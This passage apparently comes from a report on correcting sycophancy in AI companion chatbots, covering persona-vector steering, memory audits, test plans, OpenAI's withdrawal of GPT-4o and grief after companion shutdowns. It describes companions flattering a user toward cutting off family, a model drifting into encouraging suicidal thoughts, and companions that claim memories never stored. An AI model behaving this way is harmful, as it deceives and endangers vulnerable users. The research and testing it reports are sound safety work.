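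1. They describe the trait in words, and another model writes pairs of system prompts, one that encourages sycophancy and one that discourages it.
2. The model under study answers questions under both kinds of prompt.
3. At a chosen layer, the researchers average the activations over the words of each reply, and then over all the replies of each kind.
4. They subtract the average without the trait from the average with it, and the difference is the persona vector.

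To change the trait, the software adds a multiple of this vector each time the model produces a token, which is a word or part of one:

new activations = old activations + α × persona vector

A positive α strengthens sycophancy and a negative α weakens it. In Lambert's example of a vector for "evil", the model gives slightly less ethical advice at α = 0.5, suggests manipulation at 1.5, and produces extreme content with apparent enthusiasm at 2.5. Sycophancy likewise ranges from mild agreeableness to absurd flattery. Nobody has established how far developers can adjust a trait, and some research suggests that larger adjustments have less effect beyond a certain point.

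Chen and colleagues found that subtracting the vector from a finished model reduced unwanted traits but could also lower scores on a test of general knowledge. According to Lambert, fine-tuning generally works better than this kind of steering, so the vector may be more useful before or during training.

Developers can use the sycophancy vector to screen training data. The software measures how far each example would push the model towards sycophancy, compared with what the model would have written anyway, and flags the worst examples. This can catch examples that a model screening the text would miss. Developers can also add the vector during training. Because the vector already supplies the flattery in the examples, the weights don't have to change in that direction to fit them, so the model is less sycophantic after the vector is removed than it would otherwise be. In Chen's experiments,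 this preserved general ability better than subtracting the vector after training.

The vector can also help predict how sycophantic a reply will be before the companion writes it, based on the activations at the end of Paul's message. The company could therefore intervene only in the conversations that need it.

In a follow-up study, Feng and colleagues extracted ten vectors for the Big Five, a standard set of personality dimensions, one for each end of each dimension. The vectors for outgoing and solitary pointed in nearly opposite directions, as they should, while vectors from different dimensions overlapped little. For nine of the ten, the measured trait rose almost linearly as the researchers increased the vector's strength. These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to adjust one trait alone. But the ten vectors included compassion and not sycophancy, so the study doesn't show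 whether a developer can remove a companion's flattery without changing its kindness.

Lu and colleagues mapped more than 275 characters in the same way. The characters differed mainly in how closely they resembled the model's default assistant. Engineers and analysts were close to it, while bards, prophets and romantics were far away. In a conversation with a simulated user in emotional distress, a Llama model moved steadily away from the assistant and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. The researchers reduced this by capping the activations, which keeps them within a safe range along that one direction.

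A companion company would have trouble copying the cap directly. If a romantic partner persona is naturally far from the assistant persona, pulling it back may make it safer but also make it talk like an analyst. The company would have to find a limit that stops the dangerous drift and still preserves the character's personality.

### What subtraction does to warmth

A made-up model with two dimensions shows why removing sycophancy can make a companion cold. Suppose the model's state while it answers Paul is **h** = (2, 1). The warmth direction is **w** = (1, 0), and the sycophancy direction is **v** = (0.6, 0.8). Both directions have length 1.

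We measure a trait by multiplying each number in the state by the matching number in the trait's direction and adding the results. Warmth is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2. Sycophancy is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The two directions overlap because the sycophancy direction, **v**, has a warmth component of 0.6.

The developer subtracts 2**v**, which is (1.2, 1.6), to remove all the sycophancy. The state becomes (0.8, −0.6), so warmth also falls, from 2 to 0.8.

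To protect warmth, the developer can first remove the warmth component from the sycophancy direction. Subtracting 0.6**w** from **v** leaves (0, 0.8), which is at right angles to **w**. The state has a component of 1 along that direction, and removing it gives (2, 0). Warmth stays at 2, but sycophancy falls only from 2 to 2 × 0.6 = 1.2.

| Correction | State | Warmth | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
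| None | (2, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Remove all of **v** | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.8 | 0 |
| Remove only the part at right angles to **w** | (2, 0) | 2 | 1.2 |
| Push further at right angles to **w** | (2, −1.5) | 2 | 0 |

The correction in the bottom row keeps all the warmth and removes all the sycophancy, but it moves the second number from 1 to −1.5, further than either of the other corrections. We don't know what else that number controls. In a real model, changing it that much might make the companion contrarian or damage its grammar.

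The remaining 1.2 has two possible explanations. The flattering replies that the researchers used to find **v** may also have been warmer, so that the vector partly measures warmth by mistake. In that case the leftover score is harmless. Or warmth may really make the model agree more, as Ibrahim's results suggest, and Paul's companion will go on endorsing his plans, only less often. The company can't tell which is true from the score alone, so it has to read the replies.

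Asking for affection in both system prompts, but for agreement in only one, can also make a better vector. Much of the warmth should cancel out in the subtraction, and what remains should be closer to the trait the company wants to remove.

A fixed subtraction also changes replies that need no correction. Suppose that on another evening the companion's state is (1, −0.75), which gives a warmth of 1 and a sycophancy of zero. Subtracting the same 2**v** lowers its warmth to −0.2. A cap like Lu's, placed on the sycophancy direction, would avoid this because it would act only when the sycophancy score rose above a limit.

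### What a company can promise about the shared history

A correction that preserved the companion's voice could still go wrong if the companion forgot what it knew about Paul. The records may survive an update, but current models are bad at using them. The best measurement is from ANCHOR, Wu's July 2026 audit, in which four models averaged 44.4 percent on questions about the shared history.

The audit's 2,008 synthetic conversations covered 27 invented personas, nine conversation schedules and three memory settings. Wu tested whether a persona lasted by giving each model a 102-item questionnaire and having its replies judged turn by turn. The history test had 110 questions. On questions about the user's own state, the models scored little better than the 25 percent expected from guessing among four answers, and no memory setting consistently fixed this.

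The audit found these failures in models that hadn't been updated, so a company should expect them even before it changes anything. A promise that Paul's companion will remember everything after the correction would probably be false even if the company never made the correction. The questionnaire results also sometimes didn't match how the models behaved in conversation, so a companion may describe its personality correctly and still behave differently. The results also depended on who or what did the judging.

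Such poor recall could go unnoticed for a long time because people seldom test it. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) releases 27,218 messages from ten people's conversations with an AI companion, with identifying details changed. In a random sample, only 3.4 percent of people's messages depended on something from outside the current thread. When a message did, the furthest thing it needed was typically 2,157 messages earlier. A system that looks only at the latest messages finds what it needs 95.9 percent of the time overall, but only 2.2 percent of the time when the relevant message is far back. Two of the ten people account for 73 percent of the messages, so these figures mostly describe very heavy users, who are also the people an update is likely to hurt most.

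The rare failures are the ones Paul would care about. If the new companion doesn't know that his sister drove through the night when he was in hospital, it can't gently mention her when he says that nobody in his family has ever helped him. An honest companion needs old facts like this more than a flattering one does, because a flattering one can agree with him without knowing anything about his past.

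Behnam and colleagues also found that models drew on ten earlier messages more often, by 10 to 14 percentage points, when the software labelled them "retrieved memories" instead of earlier turns from the chat. Models did this even in replies where the messages weren't useful. Renaming a heading in the prompt might therefore make the companion seem more attentive, or more intrusive, without changing its personality.

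A companion that remembers more of Paul's life may also be harder for him to give up, so better memory isn't necessarily good for him. If the company replaces the model and upgrades the memory in the same release, it may strengthen the attachment whose effects it is trying to limit, and will find it harder to tell which change caused which result.

A company can safely promise to keep Paul's records, to say which trait it is changing, and to publish how the old and new versions did on the same tests. It shouldn't promise that the companion will seem the same to him, because it doesn't control how he recognises her.

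### What to test before release

The company should run the old and new versions on the same messages and set its pass marks before seeing any results. The marks below are invented examples of the standard a company might choose for Paul's companion.

| What to measure | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Unfounded endorsement | Tell the companion about 500 quarrels, each once from either side, and count how often it says that both people were right | At most a quarter of the old rate |
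| Agreement with false beliefs | Ask factual questions plainly, then with a wrong belief, then with a wrong belief and sadness | Fewer errors than the old version in all three forms |
| Justified support | Describe violence, threats or a plainly reasonable decision | No drop from the old version |
| Warmth | Show people pairs of old and new replies in random order and ask which is kinder | New version chosen in 45 to 55 percent of pairs |
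| Shared history | Ask about facts from thousands of messages ago, using the memories of volunteers | No more than 2 points below the old version |
| Lasting effect | Repeat the other tests after 5, 50 and 200 exchanges, with old flattering replies in the history | The same marks at every length |

The two-sided quarrels make flattery easy to detect because both people usually can't be entirely right. The factual questions come from Ibrahim's design, which exposed a problem that ordinary benchmarks missed.

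For a trait that fosters dependence, the company would need different scenes. Simulated users could say goodbye, cancel a subscription or suggest ending the relationship. Hiniker also found companions that begged for love and initiated sexual interactions the user didn't want, so the test should include users who show no interest in sex and users who say no.

Showing that a new version is as warm as the old one requires an equivalence test with enough responses. If a company asks 100 people to choose between old and new replies, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, and it may find "no significant difference" only because it asked too few people. With 1,600 independent choices, the margin is about 2.5 points, so an even split would support the claim that the two versions are equally warm to within 5 points. *ZifaMem* (Fang, 2026) used the same 5-point margin to conclude that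 two memory systems were equivalent on a preference measure chosen in advance. Ibrahim and colleagues also used an automatic measure, which calculates whether a text is more likely to follow "The friend said" or "The stranger said". It takes little enough computation to run on every trial version, but it gives higher scores to intimate language and doesn't measure whether the kindness is appropriate.

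*CompanionBench* (2026) provides a ten-point scale for rating the relationship itself. A companion gets the lowest score if it ignores what the user told it before or brings up the past invasively, such as by reciting what he said on Tuesday. It gets the highest score if it refers to earlier conversations naturally, recognises a returning theme without making the user explain it again, and keeps a steady tone. The scale would show whether a corrected companion remembers Paul's quarrel accurately but discusses it impersonally.

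The memory test should use real stored records from people who agree to it. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) recommends treating an upgrade as a migration of memory, testing the new model on the old records and rebuilding the entire search index. If a fact goes missing, engineers should find out whether the software failed to store, find or use it, because each failure needs a different repair. They should also inspect the records directly. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) describes a month-long trial of a companion called Lita, which had separate stores for recent messages, facts about each user and observations of the user's habits. The researchers gave users a questionnaire, checked the running software against its design and kept complete logs of its behaviour. Paul's company needs similar checks because a companion can claim to remember something that the software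 never stored.

The company should also compare the old and new companions in long conversations. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models with an assigned persona lost its knowledge, style and consistency as a dialogue went on, and became excessively cautious in conversations centred on the persona. If the new companion turns stiff after 200 exchanges, the old one may have done so too, and the correction may not be the cause. Because ANCHOR's scores changed with the evaluator, at least two different models should grade the replies, and people should check a sample of the grades.

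Some versions will probably be honest enough but not warm enough. One might endorse both sides in 3 percent of quarrels but be much less kind than the old companion, while another endorses both in 8 percent and sounds just like it. The company should decide how much unfounded endorsement it can accept, then release the warmest version below that limit. If every version below the limit is cold, the company can leave the companion's general manner alone and intervene only when a conversation turns to cutting people off. That would protect Paul at one in the morning after his father's party, and he would notice no difference on most other nights.

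## Deciding whether users may keep the old version

Some users will ask for the old companion back, however well a company tests a correction. Paul's company could refuse, or it could give him legacy access to the companion that encouraged him to leave his family. OpenAI faced this choice with GPT-4o and changed its decision twice in about six months.

### How OpenAI removed GPT-4o twice

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o without warning. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* reports that OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. Complaints filled ChatGPT's Reddit forum almost at once. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said GPT-4o "wasn't just a tool for me" and had helped with anxiety and depression.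 The change also broke other users' established ways of working.

Three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4o would return. He admitted that suddenly withdrawing models people relied on for their work "was a mistake". The model was back within days, but only for paying users. OpenAI set no end date for their access, and Altman said the company would watch how much they used the model before deciding how long to keep it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast and Thinking modes* reported that people could also hover over the "Regenerate" button to see which model had written an answer.

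The next dispute was about routing. On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) said the company would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". Reasoning models spend longer on a problem before they answer, and in OpenAI's tests they followed its safety rules more consistently. Later that month, people who had selected GPT-4o noticed that other models were answering some of their messages. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system might switch models for individual messages when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that on 3 October the company updated GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, to handle distress as well as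 the reasoning model did, and began routing these messages to it instead.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and did so. A Reddit user quoted in TechRadar's *'I'm grieving'* (2026) wrote, "I'm grieving, like so many others." A petition to keep the model had almost 21,000 signatures by then, and 23,930 by October. On 28 February, more than 30 people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters with several hundred paper cranes.

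### OpenAI's reasons and the users' answers

OpenAI (2026) said in its January announcement that it had restored GPT-4o because some paying users needed more time to move their creative work and preferred the model's warmth. It had since improved the personality of its newer models and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and retiring it would let the company focus on the models most people used.

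A share of 0.1 percent is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, but OpenAI's percentage is for a single day, and the announcement doesn't give the number of daily users, so the total is uncertain.

Campaigners answered that the percentage was misleading. In a petition launched on 2 February, which 量子位 describes, they objected that ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 for months, so anyone who wanted GPT-4o had to switch back by hand, and that free users couldn't select it at all. Leaving out free users raises the percentage considerably. If 5 percent of users paid, for example, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who could choose GPT-4o. A daily figure also misses people who talked to GPT-4o only at weekends. Still, most paying users had almost certainly switched to other models.

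OpenAI's announcement didn't say that GPT-4o was unsafe, although the company had evidence that the model was less safe than its successor. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesired replies from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance. In November 2025, a member of OpenAI's technical staff publicly called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model".

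The reason a company gives for withdrawing a model affects what users can fairly ask for. If GPT-4o was only unpopular and expensive to run, its users could have offered to pay more. If it was dangerous, more money wouldn't have solved the problem, and OpenAI would have had to explain why it kept selling access for six months. Routing could be part of that explanation, since it was supposed to keep GPT-4o out of the most dangerous conversations.

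### What remains of GPT-4o

After OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, developers and users with some technical skill could still reach it through OpenAI's API, which lets other software send messages to a model. But on 17 February OpenAI also removed the API version that was updated to match the one in ChatGPT. It had not published a fixed copy of that version, so the most recent one still available dates from November 2024. Someone who moved to the API to save a companion might find that it sounded different.

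Even this access is ending. OpenAI scheduled the oldest version, from May 2024, to close on 23 October 2026. The two remaining text versions will close on 14 January 2027, according to OpenAI's list of retirements. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. It announced the January closure only three months ahead and gave no reason in the list. Some developers may be able to keep a model after its closure by arranging dedicated computing capacity through OpenAI's sales team, but that is little help to someone who misses a companion.

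### Whether the option to go back reduces grief

In 2023, Luka let existing Replika users return to the earlier version. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues later tested the effect of such an offer in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). They asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Some read that their companion thought and acted as before, while others read that it had lost interest in deep conversation, rejected their attempts to spend time together and turned cold. About half of each group also read that they could return to the original. Everyone then rated how much they would mourn.

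| Imagined update | Mourning without the option to revert (0–100) | Mourning with it (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| The companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |
| Nothing changes | 8 | 16 |

Without the option to undo it, the cold update raised mourning by about 42 points. The option reduced that increase by 12 points, or a little more than a quarter. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that companies are better off avoiding such changes than relying on letting users undo them. The option also made people less likely to see the companion as a different one, which may be why it helped. However, the researchers had planned to test a different explanation and changed the analysis after seeing the data, so this one needs to be tested in a new study.

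Offering people a way back roughly doubled mourning when nothing had changed. The researchers suggest that the offer made people suspect a hidden difference. This matters for Paul's company, which wants a correction that most users barely notice on most evenings. A large "restore my old companion" button could convince those users that their old companion was gone. The company still has to tell everyone what it changed, but it could put the restore option in the settings menu, where people who feel a difference can look for it.

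The participants imagined an update, and 77 percent of them had no subscription, so the results may not apply to people who have paid for a partner for years. The original companion in the scenario also had no harmful trait, and the offer of legacy access had no end date. The experiment therefore estimates how much that access comforts people, but not how much harm it allows.

### Who chooses the old version

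The people most eager to keep an old version may be the ones the correction was meant to protect. Suppose a company has a million users, 10,000 of whom are emotionally dependent on their companions, and it offers everyone the old version. If 30 percent of the dependent users and 1 percent of the rest keep it, the old version will have 3,000 dependent users and 9,900 others. The correction would then fail to reach 30 percent of the people who most needed it, and dependent users would make up 23 percent of those on the old version, compared with 1 percent of all users. But more than three-quarters of the people who kept the old version would not be dependent, so the company would be wrong to assume that a user who asks for it is dependent.

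These numbers are invented, and the real ones for GPT-4o are hard to estimate. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That is close to the 0.1 percent who chose GPT-4o each day, but they may not have been the same people.

For *GPT-4o Community Impact Survey*, Duchesne and Xu (2025) recruited 645 people through the #keep4o hashtag and a Reddit forum for complaints about ChatGPT. Of the 549 who used or had used GPT-4o, 65 percent reported a disability, illness or mental-health condition. Among current users with such a condition, 90 percent had looked for another model to meet their needs, and 95 percent of those who looked said they had found no adequate replacement. The survey offers some evidence about committed users, but the sample was self-selected and both researchers disclose that they belong to the #keep4o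 movement.

These figures make the decision harder, even if they overstate the problem. Someone who relies on GPT-4o to organise the day may lose more than other users when it disappears. Someone with a serious mental illness may be in more danger from a model that handles a crisis badly, and one person can be in both positions.

### Six ways to handle the old version

Every arrangement leaves somebody with a risk, including those that give users most of what they ask for.

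| Arrangement | What users keep | Who bears the main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent access | The whole old version | Users harmed by the trait, and the company that knowingly keeps offering it |
| Time-limited access | The whole old version until a set date | Users harmed before that date, and users who grieve when it comes |
| Access after an explanation | The old version, if they still want it | Users who accept the risk when calm and face it in a crisis |
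| Adult-only access | The old version, if they are over 18 | Vulnerable adults, and children whom the age check misses |
| User-set warmth | A tone they like, without the rest of the old version | Users who valued something the settings don't cover |
| Released weights | A copy that the company can't take back | Users and the people around them, with no company able to intervene |

Anthropic has shown that long-term access is possible for at least one model. In August 2025, about 200 people held a funeral in San Francisco for its Claude 3 models after the company shut off access to them. That November, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had released publicly for as long as the company exists. When it retired another model, Claude Opus 3, in January 2026, it kept the model available to paying users. The case for doing the same with GPT-4o is weaker, because clinicians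 found that it responded worse than its successor to people in distress. A company that keeps an old version permanently also can't repair it without changing what users wanted to keep.

Keeping the old model available for a limited time lets people try others while they still have it. Platformer argued after the August protest that users should get at least several months, except where a model poses a catastrophic risk. Paying users of GPT-4o got about six months, but they learned the end date only 15 days ahead. OpenAI has since set the end date at the start of the final period, which was 90 days for o3, a reasoning model, and 30 days for GPT-4.5. Knowing the date may help people prepare, but a strongly attached user could also grow more attached over three months.

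The company could let Paul keep the old version after using the paired quarrels described earlier to show him how readily his companion takes sides. If he still wanted it, his choice would be much better informed than his acceptance of the terms of service. But a choice he makes on a quiet afternoon is a poor guide to what he would want at one in the morning after a quarrel. He also can't accept a risk on behalf of his mother, whom the companion may accuse of never having loved him. The company could reduce these problems by asking him again every few months and keeping its crisis safeguards on in both versions.

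OpenAI's January announcement mentioned another approach, which was to limit access by age. The company was working towards a version of ChatGPT for adults, and already used software in most markets to estimate whether a user was under 18. An age limit makes sense for romantic talk, because the objection to it is mainly about children. It does much less about flattery or bad crisis replies, because Paul and an adult in a manic episode would both pass the age check. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is 70,000 people for every 100 million users.

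### Warmth as a setting

User-set warmth is the only arrangement in the table meant to separate what people love from what the company wants to correct. ChatGPT users can choose a base style such as "Friendly" and adjust warmth, enthusiasm and emoji use. Cheng and colleagues' finding that tone alone did no measurable harm supports this approach.

But Ibrahim and colleagues found that prompting a model for warmth can also make it less accurate, so someone who turns warmth up to its maximum could get some of the old flattery back. Before release, the company should run its tests for unfounded endorsement at every setting, and limit the range if the warmest setting fails.

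These settings also don't replace everything people valued. A warmth control can't reproduce a particular sense of humour or the way a model responds to a half-finished thought. OpenAI treated the settings as a reason to retire GPT-4o, but the campaign to keep it continued. The settings will help users who found the new companion cold more than those who believe it is someone else.

### Releasing the weights

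Some campaigners now ask OpenAI to release the model's weights instead of running the model itself. In July 2026, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organisation asked OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version under a licence that would let anyone use and modify them. If OpenAI wasn't ready to decide, the coalition wanted a public promise not to delete the model. On 7 October, a long-standing supporter who posts as BlueBeba proposed a general policy for retired models, asking only for the finished weights and not the training data or methods. OpenAI had not responded by mid-October.

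The request to preserve GPT-4o is easy to grant. Caswell (2026) reports in *Where do old AI models go when they die?* that companies almost never completely delete a retired model, and that some retired models keep running behind the scenes. Storing the model's file doesn't expose users to the harmful trait, and it lets the company change its mind later.

Publishing the weights is different because nobody can undo it. The coalition argues that it would be safe because OpenAI rated GPT-4o a low risk for cyberattacks, biological threats and acting autonomously in its 2024 system card, a safety report on the model. But OpenAI also rated the model's persuasiveness a medium risk, which matters more in a companion. Although the March 2025 version predates the April update that made GPT-4o more flattering, the lawsuits over the model include complaints about its behaviour before that update.

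If the company released the weights, it could no longer change a companion, even to repair it. Most people couldn't run such a model at home, so they would probably depend on another host, which might offer fewer safeguards than OpenAI and could also change or close the service. That may be why the February petition for the weights had only 472 signatures by October, about one for every 50 on the petition to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

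A company can decide this trait by trait. If the old version fails people in a crisis, the company should not offer it unchanged, however many users ask. If people miss the tone, a tone setting is better than keeping the whole model available. If the problem is flattery in ordinary conversations, it seems reasonable to keep the old version available for a few months after a frank explanation, because this gives people time to adjust without exposing them to the flattery indefinitely.

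### Routing as a compromise

Routing seems to avoid the dilemma by sending only risky messages to a safer model, so users keep the version they love for the rest of the conversation. The clinicians' ratings suggest that this could make a real difference for GPT-4o. However, OpenAI chose unusually difficult conversations for them to rate, so the results don't show how often GPT-4o failed in everyday use. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

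The effect of routing depends largely on which messages the software treats as risky. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI had first described routing as a response to "acute distress", while Turley's statement covered any sensitive or emotional topic. For someone who uses ChatGPT as a companion, such topics could include most of what they want to talk about.

Even a narrow trigger would produce many false alarms, because dangerous messages are rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.05 percent of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, which is 50 in every 100,000. Suppose the software detects 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It would route 45 messages correctly and about 1,000 unnecessarily, so about 96 percent of the switches would be mistakes. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of unsafe conversations.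 One unnecessary switch does far less harm than a missed suicide threat, but people may stop confiding in a companion whose voice keeps changing for no apparent reason.

Of the 421 current GPT-4o users in Duchesne and Xu's survey, 71 percent reported being routed to another model during creative writing, 86 percent felt they had to censor themselves, and 77 percent had begun to avoid personal or difficult subjects. The survey attracted people who were angry about routing, so the rates among all GPT-4o users are probably lower. But if even a few people hide their distress to keep the model they chose, the software can't detect that distress and protect them.

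OpenAI had announced the plan in September, and ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, but users had to discover individual switches for themselves. In *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a user complained on OpenAI's forum that answers in conversations set to GPT-4o were labelled "GPT-5 used". A user in another thread there, *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025), said that the switch was hard to see in the mobile app and suspected that OpenAI was really trying to save money. A subscriber quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* complained of "silent overrides" and wrote that adults deserve to choose their model.

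A subscriber has a strong case against being switched to a safer model when a message is only sad or personal, but a much weaker one when it suggests immediate danger. A brief intervention in a crisis is close to the soft paternalism that Feinberg accepted. The company should therefore switch models only for a narrow set of messages, mark every switched reply, explain the reason, and return the user to the chosen version afterwards. It should also train the safer model to use the companion's normal tone, so the switch doesn't feel like a rejection.

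If Paul writes that he is about to block his whole family, the company could use a small label to tell him that another model is answering because the decision is serious. He might find that reassuring, or he might feel that a stranger has interrupted, as some Replika users did when they received Luka's scripted refusals. The company should test several wordings with calm volunteers before showing one to a user in crisis.

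## Giving notice and helping users through the change

A company should be the first to tell its users about the change, whatever it does with the old version. A warning can spare people the shock that Replika's users had in 2023, but it also gives them time to dread the change, and the harmful behaviour usually continues in the meantime. Some of the best evidence on what people do with a warning comes from an app that shut down.

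### The Soulmate shutdown

In September 2023, users of the companion app Soulmate learned that they had about a week left with their companions. Al-Sibai reported in *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI "Soulmate" App Suddenly Shuts Down* that the company behind the app had changed hands and was closing it, apparently for business reasons. Many of Soulmate's few thousand active users had come from Replika after Luka restricted erotic role-play, so for some this was the second loss of the year.

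Jaime Banks, a communication researcher at Syracuse University, got ethics approval for a study within about 24 hours of seeing users discuss the closure online, according to Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* She collected written answers from 58 users around the time of the shutdown. A few were only disappointed, but many described losing a person. Syracuse University's *The Rise of AI Companionship* quotes one user who wrote, "She is dead along with the family we created". The users knew they had been talking to software but told Banks that their feelings about the connection were real.

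Banks named the study *Deletion, Departure, Death* (2024) after three ways people understood what had happened. Some saw a company switching off a piece of technology, others the end of a relationship, and others a death. According to the summary in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, people who felt the companion was portable tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who felt it belonged to the app grieved for something they could not get back.

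Al-Sibai describes two users who took these different routes. When Mike Hepp heard about the closure, he asked his companion, Sam, a series of questions and used the answers to build a copy in another app, Kindroid. Kindroid has users write a backstory, so he wrote that a hurricane had destroyed Soulmate's offices in Florida and that he had gone looking for Sam and found her in the new app. He felt that she had "picked up where we left off". Hilary Coyote asked her companion, Allur, whether she should recreate him elsewhere, and the chatbot advised against it. She devised a mourning ritual and held it the day before the app closed. She also set up a Zoom support group for other users.

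A week was enough for both of them, but the study can't show whether a month would have been better or how the 58 people were doing a year later.

### Why some people keep trying to repair a companion

Because the companion is still there after a correction, people can reasonably wonder whether they might get the old one back. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab studied how such beliefs affect people in *"Death" of a Chatbot*. They collected 830,448 posts from five Reddit communities, most of them from the Character.AI forum, and had 307,717 left after discarding deleted, removed or empty posts. An OpenAI model then flagged 86,551 as possibly about the loss or end of a relationship with a companion. The researchers read about 800 posts by hand in six rounds, stopping when two in a row produced nothing new.

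The findings therefore rest on about 800 posts, and the 86,551 flagged posts are a poor measure of how many people lost a companion. When the researchers checked the model against their own reading of 500 random posts, 27 of the 68 posts it had flagged were false alarms, and it had missed 9 of the 50 relevant ones. It also flagged 28 percent of the full collection but only 14 percent of that sample, so false alarms may make up an even larger share of all the flagged posts.

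People who thought a change was reversible often got stuck trying to reverse it. They reloaded old conversations, looked for ways round the new restrictions and moved their companions from one service to another. One person repeatedly fed archives of letters and shared adventures into the software, and each time saw the companion "glitch, and die again". The person could not stop, and called this an addiction and a "cyclical sequence of pain". People who thought the loss was final were more likely to look back on the relationship and move on.

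A developer correcting a trait should expect these repair attempts. Users tended to blame the platform for new safeguards and model updates, so many still thought there was a companion to rescue. Their words did not show whether they had given up hope, since some who spoke of a companion's death later tried to reincarnate it.

People who chose to end the relationship themselves found more closure, though the researchers saw fewer of these endings. One user who felt overwhelmed by dependence worked with a separate, non-romantic AI assistant to draw up rules against reopening the chat, sending one last message or looking for a replacement character. But the user thought outside support had mattered most: "I did not stay alone in my own head with it." Another user, whose companion had helped them realise they were transgender, left because they wanted to live openly offline, and said that leaving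 hurt.

People who decide to leave know what happened and whether it is final, which may be why these endings were easier. But they may also have more friends to turn to, or may have been losing interest already. The study looked at posts from many people but didn't follow anyone over time, so it can't separate these explanations.

The repair cycles are compatible with De Freitas and colleagues' finding that an option to restore the original companion reduced expected mourning, because their participants imagined an option that worked, but many of the Reddit users were searching for one that didn't exist. A company should either offer a working way back until a stated date or say plainly that there isn't one. OpenAI did neither consistently with GPT-4o. It restored the model once, which gave users good reason to hope that protest would work again.

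### Ambiguous loss and four ideas for better endings

Pauline Boss, a family therapist, uses the term ambiguous loss for a loss that people can neither confirm nor rule out. The family of a missing soldier doesn't know whether to hold a funeral. A woman has dinner every Sunday with her father, who has dementia and no longer knows who she is. A corrected companion is more like the father, because it still answers to the same name but the user feels that someone has gone.

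Other people may also think the user has nothing to grieve about. The sociologist Kenneth Doka calls grief that others don't recognize disenfranchised grief. Banks worries that without recognition, people "may be going through deep grief with no support", as she told Syracuse University.

The MIT researchers propose four design principles in response and illustrate them with mock-ups of an app whose companion is a small cloud. Closure means giving users clear endings that they can start themselves. In the mock-up, the companion describes the relationship as having "a beginning, a middle, and an end". Restoration means helping people alternate between mourning and getting on with their lives, so the app reviews the social skills they have practised. Practice means using role-play to rehearse real encounters, such as approaching a possible friend at lunch, with an exit button always on the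 screen. Relatedness means directing users towards other people, so the app opens a draft message to a friend.

Nobody had tested these designs in a trial when the paper came out, and the researchers describe them as material for discussion. They acknowledge that some users have no accepting friends or family to turn to. Congratulating such a user on outgrowing the companion could be cruel.

The designs also suit endings better than corrections. Paul's companion will still be there the next evening, and a farewell ceremony might convince him that it had died. For a company, the most useful part of the closure principle is telling users plainly what has changed and whether the change is permanent.

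### What companies have done

The same paper found no major companion platform with a deliberately designed ending. Practice on the more basic matters varies widely.

| Change | Warning to users | Main reason | What users could keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika's limits on erotic role-play, February 2023 | None | Safety and ethical standards, according to Luka | The companion, and later the earlier version for existing users |
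| Soulmate's closure, September 2023 | About a week | Business reasons after a sale | Copies they built by hand in other apps |
| GPT-4o's final removal from ChatGPT, February 2026 | 15 days | Low use and improved successors, according to OpenAI | Related versions through the API, for a time |
| Qwen's companion feature, July 2026 | Immediate closure when new rules took effect | Regulation | Nothing, according to one newsletter |
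| Doubao's companion feature, July 2026 | Three months before deletion | Regulation | Characters they moved to a sister app |

Two Chinese companies responded differently to the same rule. Sixth Tone reported that Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao both dropped their companion features on 15 July. Doubao gave users until 15 October to move their characters to its sister app, Maoxiang, but the two apps' servers weren't connected, which complicated the move. Qwen offered neither export nor migration, according to the newsletter *Loving Something Unsupervised*.

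Users often had to arrange their own farewells and support. Soulmate's users posted digital memorials and commissioned portraits of their companions, and Replika's forum moderators supplied links to suicide hotlines. When a company removes something people paid for, it should offer to refund the unused part of their subscription without waiting for them to ask.

### Anthropic's commitments on retiring models

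Anthropic has made some of the most detailed public promises about retiring models. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it pledged to preserve the weights of its public models and of models that see significant use inside the company. It also promised to interview each model about its development and use when retiring it, and to record any preferences the model has about future models, though it did not promise to act on them.

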